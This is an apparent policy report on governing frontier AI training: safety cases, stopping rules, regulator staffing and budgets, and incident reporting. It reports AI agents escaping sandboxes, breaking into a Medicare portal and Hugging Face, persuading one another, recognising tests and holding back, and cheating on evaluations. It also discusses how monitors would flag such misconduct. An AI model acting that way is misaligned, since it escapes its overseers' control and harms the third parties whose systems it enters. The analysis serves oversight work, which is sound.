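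Choosing what to measure is also a problem. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, with proof of adequate safeguards required before a model crosses each limit. InfoCom, a Greek technology publication, reports that they favoured basing the limits on perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published scores come from its internal code and outsiders cannot verify them, so an official enforcing a limit based on them would have to trust the company's own measurements.

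The management-based draft gives the company the most room. The company could publish a stopping condition that it never expected to trigger, or one with generous exceptions. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is a serious example of such a plan. If a model under development reaches the "Critical" level of capability, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards for deployment, but OpenAI's leaders, overseen by a board committee, may reject its advice. Another clause, quoted by AiNews, lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

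All of that would satisfy the draft. An official could penalise OpenAI for ignoring its own procedure but could do nothing about a poor decision that complied with it. Some management-based laws are weaker still. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to write a plan for using less, and a state-authorised planner must certify it. But Coglianese and Lazer point out that the law does not make companies follow their plans, and that the public cannot see them.

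A safety case puts the burden of proof on the company, which cannot start training until the agency is convinced. A company can still comply by submitting a good argument with a false premise. In June 2026 OpenAI could have cited the design of its sandboxes, which it had tested and validated. An official who did not know about the flaws in the service the sandboxes shared would have had little reason to reject that evidence. A company could also define the training run so narrowly that its argument left out what the model would do after training.

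The effect of a rule also depends on what happens if the agency is slow. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law that would require models to be evaluated by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since renamed CAISSI) before release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that developers could release their models anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. An understaffed agency would then approve models by default. Under the safety-case draft above, developers would have to wait, so an understaffed agency would hold up the whole industry, which lawmakers might not tolerate for long.

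### What lawmakers and companies have chosen

The EU's AI Act states the main duties in broad terms. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The details are in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted in a process organised by the AI Office. The Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A provider that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying with the Act.

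The code includes a version of the rule about stopping. Signatories write a safety and security framework, set their own criteria for acceptable risk, and agree to proceed with development, release or use only if the risks meet those criteria. Before putting a model on the market, they send the AI Office a report that justifies doing so. The code therefore combines a management plan with something close to a safety case. The office does not have to approve the report, but officials can question it and use their enforcement powers. An official who thinks a company's criteria are too lax has to argue that the framework falls short of the Act.

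California's SB 53 relies more heavily on the developer's own plan. A developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its published framework, which makes the statute stronger than the one in Massachusetts. But the developer may revise the framework at any time if it publishes any material change and its reasons within 30 days. It could therefore lawfully remove a stopping condition it no longer wanted, much as Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause.

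OpenAI wrote a separate document for these laws, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. It covers released models and only those internal uses where a model might get around human oversight. In an accompanying announcement, OpenAI (2026) describes its Preparedness Framework as including internal practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". California may therefore be unable to enforce the promise of safeguards during development, which matters most for stopping a training run. Companies have a reason to limit what they promise in the legal document, since the penalties apply to it.

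In late September 2026 OpenAI proposed going further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company admits that AI developers will struggle to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because new and complicated behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

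OpenAI's proposed guidelines are fairly concrete. Developers would review training data for tasks that reward cheating, use models from the current run to attack their own sandboxes, and store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review the safety case, and each could veto the run. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. Managers responsible for training would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. That last proposal is meant to change incentives inside a company, which government rules seldom do.

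OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company had introduced safety cases by 18 November. The company's own advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. No government official has to accept the argument in a safety case, so however good the documents are, the arrangement is closer to a management plan than to the safety-case draft above. The September guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

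Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for legislation that would give officials that power. One of the five principles in his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), detailed in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), would let the authorities halt the training or deployment of a model whose safeguards did not match its capabilities. This is almost exactly the practice in the four drafts, but the statute or an agency would still have to specify which safeguards match which capabilities.

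Another of his principles is much easier to apply. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a substantially more capable model to improve the next generation, and the agency could extend the wait. Officials could check compliance using dates and access records. But a company could wait the required time without learning anything about the model, or avoid the wait by releasing many small improvements and arguing that none was substantial.

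### Words that officials cannot apply

The words "substantially", "adequate" and "acceptable" leave room for judgement, which a law on a new technology needs, but they also let companies dispute whether a duty applies to them. A cautious agency will hesitate to bring a case that depends on an undefined word, and it may spend years defining the word first.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 shows how leaving definitions to an agency can delay enforcement. Congress wanted companies that run essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours, and left it to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to define which companies and incidents the duty covered. Companies have no duty to report under the act until the agency issues its final rule. Khan noted in June 2026, four years after the act passed, that there was still no settled definition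 of a reportable incident, even though people had been dealing with cyberattacks for decades.

According to Khan, OpenAI's blueprint relies on the term "severe risk" in its provisions on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability without defining it. There is also no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems with little human involvement. The blueprint leaves CAISI to develop the methods later with the companies it will measure. Khan's main worry is that if Congress overrides state laws before those methods exist, the US could lose working statutes and have nothing usable to replace them.

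Precise definitions can also be hard to enforce. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk using thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Prosecutors can apply these thresholds more easily to a past incident than to a training run, where they would need to show beforehand that a developer's safeguards left such an incident too likely.

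### How slow is rule-making?

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied 58 workplace-safety standards in *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012). The Occupational Safety and Health Administration took between 15 months and 19 years to develop and issue each one, and more than seven years on average. Officials and outside experts blamed growing procedural requirements, changing priorities and the strict test that courts apply when companies challenge a rule.

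The EU took about 64 months to get from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026. This figure somewhat overstates the delay, because the original bill concentrated on particular uses of AI, and legislators added rules for general-purpose models late, after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 (Hadfield 2026, *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*). Counting from ChatGPT's release gives 45 months.

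AI changed a great deal during that time. METR measures the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that this length has recently doubled roughly every four months. If it had done so throughout the EU's 64 months, it would have doubled 16 times and grown more than 65,000-fold. But the trend was slower before 2024. Taking a doubling time of seven months up to the end of 2023 and four months afterwards gives

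32/7 + 32/4 ≈ 12.6 doublings,

or growth of about 6,000-fold. Seven years at the recent pace would mean 21 doublings and a factor of two million. Nobody should rely on that extrapolation, since METR already considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Over a single year, the recent pace gives three doublings, enough to turn one-hour tasks into eight-hour ones.

Models that can complete longer tasks are not necessarily more dangerous, and some rules stay useful longer than others. A requirement to store records where nobody can alter them would still make sense after task length had doubled several times, but a list of approved sandbox designs, or a test that was hard for last year's models, might be useless by the time it took effect. This is another reason for lawmakers to prefer plans and safety cases, which companies can update without a new regulation.

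Legislating quickly also has disadvantages. California's legislators introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. They could move that fast partly because they left the content of the frameworks to the companies. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench ineffective policies by acting early or leave people exposed to serious risks by waiting. They see SB 53 as a way to produce the evidence for better rules later. That defence is reasonable if California does write those rules.

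### After Chevron

In June 2024, the Supreme Court also made it harder for American agencies to defend their interpretations of ambiguous statutes. Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), federal courts had for forty years accepted an agency's interpretation if it was reasonable, even when judges would have chosen another. The Court ended this deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means, although they may still find an agency's reasoning persuasive.

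In the dispute, federal law allowed the government to require observers on herring boats, and a fisheries agency concluded that it could also make certain boat owners pay for them. An AI statute that required companies to accept outside evaluators, but did not specify who pays or what the evaluators may see, would invite the same kind of lawsuit.

Vague drafting is therefore riskier than it used to be. If Congress told an agency to halt training when safeguards are "inadequate", a developer could ask a court to read the word more narrowly, and the court would not have to prefer the agency's reading. Congress can still expressly give an agency the power to define a term within the limits of the statute, so "inadequate, as the Secretary defines by regulation" would be much safer wording. Courts also still give agencies considerable latitude on technical findings of fact, such as whether a model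 escaped from a sandbox in a test.

*Loper Bright* governs how U.S. federal courts review federal agencies, so it does not weaken the EU's AI Office. State courts in California and New York follow their own rules when they review state agencies.

### Keeping a rule up to date

One response to this delay is to put the duties in a statute and the details in a code that experts can revise. The EU's experts wrote the Code of Practice in about ten months, far less time than the Act itself took. An American agency would find this harder to copy. Khan notes that it cannot rewrite binding requirements at will, because the Administrative Procedure Act requires it to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons for each change. She also sees value in these steps, because open consultation helps prevent industry from capturing the process and companies can plan around predictable rules.

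A code based on what leading companies already do will also have the same shortcomings as their practices. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". If he is right, officials could keep the code up to date and still require too little of companies.

Lawmakers can also arrange for the thresholds to be updated. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can change this figure without new legislation. California's Department of Technology will review the definitions in SB 53 every year from 2027, but it can only make recommendations to the legislature.

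Hadfield suggests setting the threshold by what the government does not yet know. In 2023 she, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed that developers register every model above a threshold that would rise over time, starting just above GPT-4, the largest model then available. Developers would confidentially disclose the model's size, its training data, their tests and what they knew about its capabilities and risks, but would not have to meet any safety standard. Commercial customers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, so the government could quickly halt a model's deployment by suspending its registration. This avoids having to define danger in advance. But because enforcement works through the market, it gives officials information about a model that a company wants to deploy, and much less control over one still in training.

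The remaining option is to place duties on the company instead of on each model. SB 53 does this in part, since its heaviest duties depend on a developer's revenue. Officials then do not have to decide whether the latest version of a model counts as new, or whether an unreleased model is covered. Company-level duties also suit practices that continue from one model to the next, such as answering alerts and keeping experts in charge. But a revenue threshold misses a small company that makes a dangerous advance. Supervising a whole company also requires officials to judge how well its people manage risk, which takes much more skill than checking a count of computing operations.

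## Hiring officials who can judge the work

To judge how well a developer manages risk, an official must be able to do part of that work. Few people with that ability work for governments. Most work for the companies an agency would supervise, which pay far more.

### Judgements that need an expert

An official has to decide whether an evaluation measures what the company claims. A model may do badly on a test of hacking ability because the testers gave it poor tools or too little time, or because it recognised the test and held back. A high score can also mislead, because an agent may find the answers without solving the problems. The web page of CAISI, a centre within the standards institute NIST, features a research post on this kind of cheating.

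Officials also have to judge whether a safeguard would hold against someone determined to defeat it. If each dangerous request has an independent 5% chance of getting past a filter, a person who tries 50 differently worded requests has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once. A reviewer who knows this will ask how many attempts the company's testers made and how inventive they were, and ideally will also try to get past the filter.

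Judging whether a company's argument about risk is sound is the hardest task, because an argument can fail even if every statement in it is true. For instance, a reviewer could have found the weakness in OpenAI's sandboxes only by asking about the service the sandboxes shared. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a letter in which civil-society groups and researchers told EU leaders that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results.

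An agency also needs lawyers, investigators and incident-desk staff. They are essential for enforcement but cannot make these three judgements, so an agency's total headcount is a poor measure of its technical ability.

### Budgets and headcounts

Comparisons of CAISI's and UK AISI's budgets differ because they include different funds. The Associated Press put the American budget at about an eighth of the British one, counting only the $10 million a year that Congress provides. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, added half of a $10 million government loan that CAISI is spreading over two years. This brought CAISI's budget to $15 million, and UK AISI's was almost six times as large.

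A Bloomberg columnist writing in Mint gave UK AISI's annual budget as about £66 million. That is roughly $89 million at the rate Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* used in October 2026, which gives

89 / 15 ≈ 5.9 and 89 / 10 ≈ 8.9.

CAISSI has about a sixth of UK AISI's money if the loan is included and about a ninth without it. The Associated Press puts the share at an eighth, which implies a British budget nearer $80 million. An older exchange rate or a slightly different budget figure could explain the difference.

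| Agency | Money | All staff | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | $10 million a year, plus about $5 million from the loan in 2026 | Less than a third of UK AISI's (July 2026) | Unclear |
| UK AISI | About £66 million a year | About 250 (August 2025) | About 90 in August 2025; more than 100 by September 2026 |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million at the start; not an annual figure | Between 125 and 145, depending on the report (2026) | Most of the roughly 40 people in the AI safety unit; unclear elsewhere |

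Both national budgets may rise. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for UK AISI but did not give the period it covers, so the sum cannot simply be added to the annual figure. In the United States, a bill to give CAISSI a statutory basis would provide $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That amount would give CAISSI a slightly larger annual budget than UK AISI has now.

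The AI Office's headcount needs more careful reading because most of its staff do not examine frontier models. In a reply to a member of the European Parliament, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen put the total at more than 140, including over 40 in the AI safety unit. Most people in that unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Press counts of the unit in July and August 2026 were slightly lower, including the 36 in Stan's (2026) *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* put the whole office at around 125 in October.

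A second unit handles regulation and compliance. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that the two units had 71 people in August 2026, with about 40 more posts expected during 2027. A panel of 60 independent experts also advises the office, but they are not full-time examiners.

### Why the posts are hard to fill

In 2025 the EU AI Office advertised salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, on which staff pay little tax. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn seven figures. Someone on $1 million would give up at least 88% of their pre-tax pay to join the office. The Irish MEP Michael McNamara pointed out that the EU salaries would be good in almost any other sector, but the Commission's rigid pay scales leave managers little room to make an exception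 for AI.

Job security might make up for some of the difference, but the EU AI Office filled many of its recent vacancies with contract staff and published another call for them in July 2026 (EU AI Office, 2026). Jimmy Farrell of the policy group Pour Demain argues that the Commission must offer secure contracts as well as competitive pay, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. According to the same report, Wout Schellaert, a specialist in the safety unit who had tested OpenAI's models as an outside contractor, joined the Commission in early 2025 and has already left.

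Hiring at the AI Office takes several months, and some applicants accept other jobs while they wait. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) reported that the Commission said in May 2024 that the office would have more than 140 staff when it opened that June. More than a year later Transformer put the number at just over 125.

Slow hiring does more damage when people also leave quickly. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wants experts to come to CAISI for "tours of duty", which would keep its knowledge current. But if each expert stays two years and the agency takes six months to replace them, a post is empty for 6 months out of every 30, or 20% of the time. Cutting recruitment to two months would reduce that to 2 months out of every 26, or about 8%, without raising pay.

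The Commission requires AI Office staff to be EU citizens, so a British or Indian researcher who wants to work in Brussels cannot apply. Officials also feel pressure to balance the 27 nationalities, although András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, doubts that any formal rule requires it. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent is very small. Europeans with sought-after AI skills often move to the United States for higher pay or settle in cities such as London and Paris.

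The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge of CAISSI in April 2026. Transformer attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. By November the head of NIST was also running the centre as acting director, and the administration had planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House.

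Burns's removal also affects recruitment for other posts. An agency wants people with experience at a frontier developer, but a government on bad terms with that developer may hold that experience against them. A researcher with a secure job at a laboratory would reasonably hesitate to take that risk, and a higher salary would only partly compensate for it.

The EU had difficulty filling the senior posts in its AI safety unit. The unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, when the Commission chose Matthieu Delescluse, who has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience of EU telecommunications policy but no direct experience in AI safety. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and Bertuzzi (2025) found the post still empty a year later. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, had taken it by August 2026. An administrator can run a technical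 unit well, but this unit spent its first year and a half without a permanent head or a senior scientist to settle technical disputes.

### What worked at UK AISI

UK AISI began in 2023 with £100 million, about twice the EU AI Office's initial funding. Its founders made staff experience at frontier companies one of their main measures of success. Less than three months later, its recruits had more than 50 years of such experience between them, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*. The recruits included Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI.

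UK AISI pays more than ordinary civil-service posts and can hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles. Its founders also freed it from much of the usual government bureaucracy. Ian Hogarth, its chair, compared it to a start-up within government. At least two members of the EU AI Office moved to the institute in 2025.

Transformer notes that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISSI found. This is suggestive, but it isn't a fair test of the two teams' skill, because CAISSI has less money and in June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments. Transformer's sources consider CAISSI's technical staff, who include the researcher Paul Christiano, among the strongest in Washington.

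Nobody has measured which of the British arrangements mattered most. Many technical staff took a pay cut to join, so the higher salaries probably made the job affordable without matching what the laboratories paid. London also has a large supply of AI researchers, partly because of DeepMind. UK AISI does not enforce anything, and Risto Uuk, who follows EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, has pointed out that its staff may be able to concentrate entirely on advanced models. People who enjoy that research might be less keen to prepare evidence for a legal challenge.

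The Commission could copy some of this quickly, including faster hiring and a technical pay scale, but opening posts to other nationalities would mean changing or working around its citizenship requirement. CAISI offers another partial solution by inviting outside experts to take part as guest researchers as well as through ordinary federal hiring, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) describes a Senate bill that would also extend NIST's authority to hire critical technical experts through 2035.

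### Nuclear-style staffing for AI developers

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had roughly 2,800 staff in the mid-2020s and oversaw 94 commercial power reactors at 54 sites, or about 30 staff per reactor and 52 per site. These ratios overstate the attention each reactor receives, because the NRC also regulates medical isotopes, nuclear fuel and waste, and reviews new reactor designs.

It isn't clear what the equivalent of a reactor is at an AI company, so the table applies the nuclear ratios to six developers under different assumptions. The figure of five models per developer is invented, and would include models the company uses only internally.

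| If the equivalent of… | Calculation | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|
| one reactor is one developer | 6 × 30 | 180 |
| one nuclear site is one developer | 6 × 52 | about 310 |
| one reactor is one frontier model, with five per developer | 6 × 5 × 30 | 900 |

Even the lowest figure is more than four times the size of the EU's safety unit. It is close to what people who follow the AI Office have recommended. Pour Demain proposed at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, as Christoph reports. The MEP Axel Voss wanted at least 200 in the safety and compliance units, which had 71 between them in August 2026. The researcher Théophile Touzet estimated that supervising the most powerful models would probably take more than 150 people, according to Dagens PS' *EU blir världens AI-polis*. None of these estimates is based on a measured link between staff numbers and safety, so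 they do not confirm one another.

The nuclear figure may be too low or too high for AI. Reactors of the same design behave similarly for decades, while a developer may change its models and methods several times a year, so an AI examiner's knowledge goes out of date sooner. On the other hand, much of an agency's work does not grow with the number of companies. It needs one set of rules and one research programme on testing methods whether it oversees six developers or sixty. The NRC also keeps inspectors permanently at power plants, which an AI agency might not want to do.

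The cost would be small beside the industry's revenues. If each of 180 people cost $300,000 a year, including overheads, the total would be $54 million, or $9 million per developer. At $1 million per person, it would be $180 million, or $30 million per developer. The larger amount is 6% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold in California's SB 53, and a tiny fraction for one the size of Alphabet.

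### Charging the industry

Fees are an established way to raise such sums. The NRC recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates. Before Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992, the Food and Drug Administration depended on annual appropriations and had too few reviewers for its backlog. A company now pays a fee when it applies to sell a new drug, and the agency uses the money to employ more reviewers and commits to deadlines for its decisions.

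The Government Accountability Office found in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from more than two years in 1993 to just over one in 2001. The fees came with deadlines, so the extra reviewers may not explain the whole drop. A reviewer facing a deadline may also let a doubtful application through. An AI agency funded this way would need to measure how many serious problems its examiners found, as well as how fast they worked.

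An AI law would also have to base the fee on something other than applications, because none of the agencies in Europe or the United States licenses models. An annual charge based on revenue or computing power would work and would give the agency a steadier income than a fee per release. But it would leave the agency financially dependent on a handful of companies, which could give the industry influence over it.

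### Is money the real constraint?

The drug-review fees are good evidence that more money lets an agency hire the experts it needs when suitable people exist. Medical schools and universities train many doctors, pharmacologists and statisticians who never work for a drug company, and the agency could hire them once it had the funds. UK AISI's technical staff came from academia and AI safety organisations as well as from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which suggests that something similar is possible in AI. A raise of $380,000 a year would take someone at the top of the AI Office's 2025 pay range to $500,000. Giving that raise to 180 experts would cost about $68 million a year, which a government that considers frontier AI a serious danger could easily afford.

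However, Christoph thinks the supply of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models is even thinner than the AI Office's staffing. If so, agencies that raise their pay may mainly hire people from one another, as UK AISI has already done from Brussels. Agencies within the same government also compete for staff. The British budget that gave UK AISI its extra money also provided £40 million for a new unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. That unit will need many of the same people.

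Some knowledge may exist only inside the laboratories. Someone who has never trained a frontier model will find it harder to notice when a company's description of its training leaves out an awkward step. But an agency does not need 180 people with that experience. Specialists in software security can test a sandbox, and statisticians can check whether 3,000 trials support a claim. A few former laboratory researchers in each team could tell the others where to look. The shortage of insiders would then be severe for the first ten or twenty posts but much milder for the rest.

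Those first recruits will probably care about more than salary. Many of UK AISI's staff accepted less money, presumably because they thought the work mattered and expected to be able to do it. CAISSI also offers interesting work, but researchers have seen it lose two directors in four months and stop publishing its findings. A statute protecting the centre might therefore attract more recruits than the first extra $10 million. The AI Office already has a statute, so its pay and hiring rules seem more urgent.

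### AI tools for examiners

AI could let a small staff examine much more material. An agency with access to a company's logs could run automated monitors over them, as OpenAI does with its own models. It could also use models to compare a company's framework with earlier versions, flag possible gaps in a safety case and try thousands of attacks on a safeguard.

Suppose an examiner has 10,000 records of agents at work, and 10 contain serious misconduct. A tool that catches 90% of the serious cases and wrongly flags 2% of the other records will flag 9 serious cases and about 200 others. The examiner now has about 209 records to read instead of 10,000, but fewer than 1 in 20 of them are serious, and someone still has to recognise which ones. The tool also misses one serious case, and it cannot flag anything in records that the company never handed over.

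The examining model may share blind spots with the model it examines, especially if the same company made both. OpenAI's agents also persuaded one another in July, so an agency should not assume that a model will stay independent when it reads another model's arguments. Using models from several developers would help, provided that officials test these models on cases where they already know the answer.

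Agencies could also have trouble getting access to the most capable models. The EU had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos after the US imposed export controls on it, according to The New Indian Express. A European examiner might therefore have to assess a powerful new model with weaker tools than the company's own staff use. Companies can also use far more computing power to prepare their evidence than an agency can use to check it. For these reasons, AI tools would help most with routine reading, and the agency would still need people who can tell when a tool's reassuring answer is wrong.

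## Finding out what happens inside an AI company

An examiner can judge only what the agency receives. The company trained the model, keeps the logs and employs the people who were there when something went wrong, so it learns the facts first and usually decides which to pass on. Economists call this information asymmetry. The company also has more context. An official who reads that an internal service failed one afternoon can't tell whether AI agents or a routine fault caused it. Even the OpenAI staff who repaired such a failure in early July 2026 couldn't tell.

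Companies don't always know what their own models do. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for the AI Act, told journalists in Lisbon that developers are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that such ignorance and secrecy need different remedies. Outsiders could not check COMPAS, a commercial program some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, because its method was a trade secret. Forced disclosure would have solved most of that problem. Frontier models, however, can recognise a test and change their behaviour, so even someone with the weights and training logs may misjudge them. Rost rated only six arrangements, without a second rater, and admits that the pattern in the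 ratings could reflect weak institutions instead of capable models. But if the argument is right, an agency could learn everything a company knows and still misunderstand the model.

### Documents the company must supply

Companies write the documents that agencies require and submit them on a schedule or by a deadline. California receives summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months. The EU AI Office receives a report before a model goes on the market and can demand more information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each formal request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information wanted and a deadline. The Commission can fine a company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

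The office sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026. Some went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a press report that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, and that the office had judged the documents insufficient.

The threat of a fine discourages a company from leaving things out of its answer, but officials have to know what to ask. EU officials would not have requested the contents of the message board that OpenAI's agents were using in June, because they didn't know it existed. A broad request for "all security incidents" avoids this problem but lets the company decide what counts as an incident.

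A formal demand may also produce little. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of OpenAI and served a subpoena in September 2026, then sued in November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI replied with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI disputes this account. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and had published its own technical report and an independent one. No court has tested the allegations.

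According to the complaint, OpenAI did admit that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is hard to interpret without the details that Bonta says he could not get, because it could include both serious attacks and brief lapses that harmed nobody.

### Incident reports and their record in 2026

An incident report should reach the agency within days. California allows 15 days after discovery, and New York will allow 72 hours. The EU's Code of Practice asks for a first report within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two days for a serious disruption to critical infrastructure. The European limits start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, so a company that monitors its agents badly has more time to report in practice.

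In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, and the Australian government heard about it in September. A strict reporting deadline could have shortened the wait between August and September, but not the time OpenAI took to discover the intrusion. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident so narrowly that the intrusion probably would not have needed a report. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act requires a developer to warn a foreign government whose systems its agents have entered.

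Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that AI companies that year often disclosed breakouts weeks or months afterwards, sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. According to the California complaint, OpenAI said it learned of the attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face itself.

Virkkunen had a similar experience in Brussels. She said that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents as the AI Act requires, but that the reports gave her officials no overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. The AI Office therefore asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which incidents took place in Europe.

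Companies also have to decide whether an event is an incident. In September Google said that a Gemini model had got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the model had guessed credentials it believed were within the scope of the evaluation. An engineer reading the log might have filed the event as a badly configured test. In the same month OpenAI published a disclosure framework that favours transparency "even when significance is uncertain". That should keep fewer doubtful cases inside the company, though it can't help with cases nobody notices.

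Officials can easily misread the number of incidents a company reports. Suppose two developers each have 100 incidents in a year. One has good monitoring, detects 80 and reports them all. The other detects five and reports those. An agency that ranked companies by reported incidents would consider the second developer 16 times safer, and the first would learn that detecting more incidents counts against it. Aviation partly addresses this problem with confidential reporting, which limits the penalty for admitting a mistake.

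Victims can report an attack without going through the AI company. SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from the public as well as from developers, so a hosting company that noticed an attack could report it. The victim often won't know which developer's model was responsible, but the office could compare the victim's account with what developers had filed.

### Why testing before release comes too late

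Model testing gives an agency evidence that the company did not write. But the company usually decides which version the testers get, for how long and with what tools. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied the final version, another version without its usual restrictions, access to the models' unedited written reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about risk (METR, 2026). METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the account METR published. CAISI and UK AISI also need developers' consent for access.

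Testers have often received the final checkpoint, the copy of the model saved at the end of training, shortly before its public release. By then the model has spent months inside the company. During reinforcement learning it attempts many tasks, often with tools that can run code, and it may escape through a flaw in the sandbox. Employees may then use it to write software or help train the next model. If training takes four months and internal use another two, a tester who gets the model for the last two weeks has access to it for about 8% of that time.

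Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes what can go wrong earlier. A misaligned model could set up an unauthorised copy of itself on the company's computers, or tamper with its successor's training. Apollo, which tests models for covert disobedience, adds that much of the risk depends on the controls around a model, such as whether monitors cover every internal use and how staff respond to a warning. Someone who tests the model over a network connection sees none of this. Apollo concludes that final-checkpoint testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to provide embedded evaluators, but the timing supports it, because the attack came from an unreleased research model during an internal test.

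Testing before release is still worthwhile for dangers that begin with release, such as criminals using a model to find security flaws. But an agency that relies on this testing to find dangers that arise inside the company will learn of them too late.

### Does the AI Act cover models under test?

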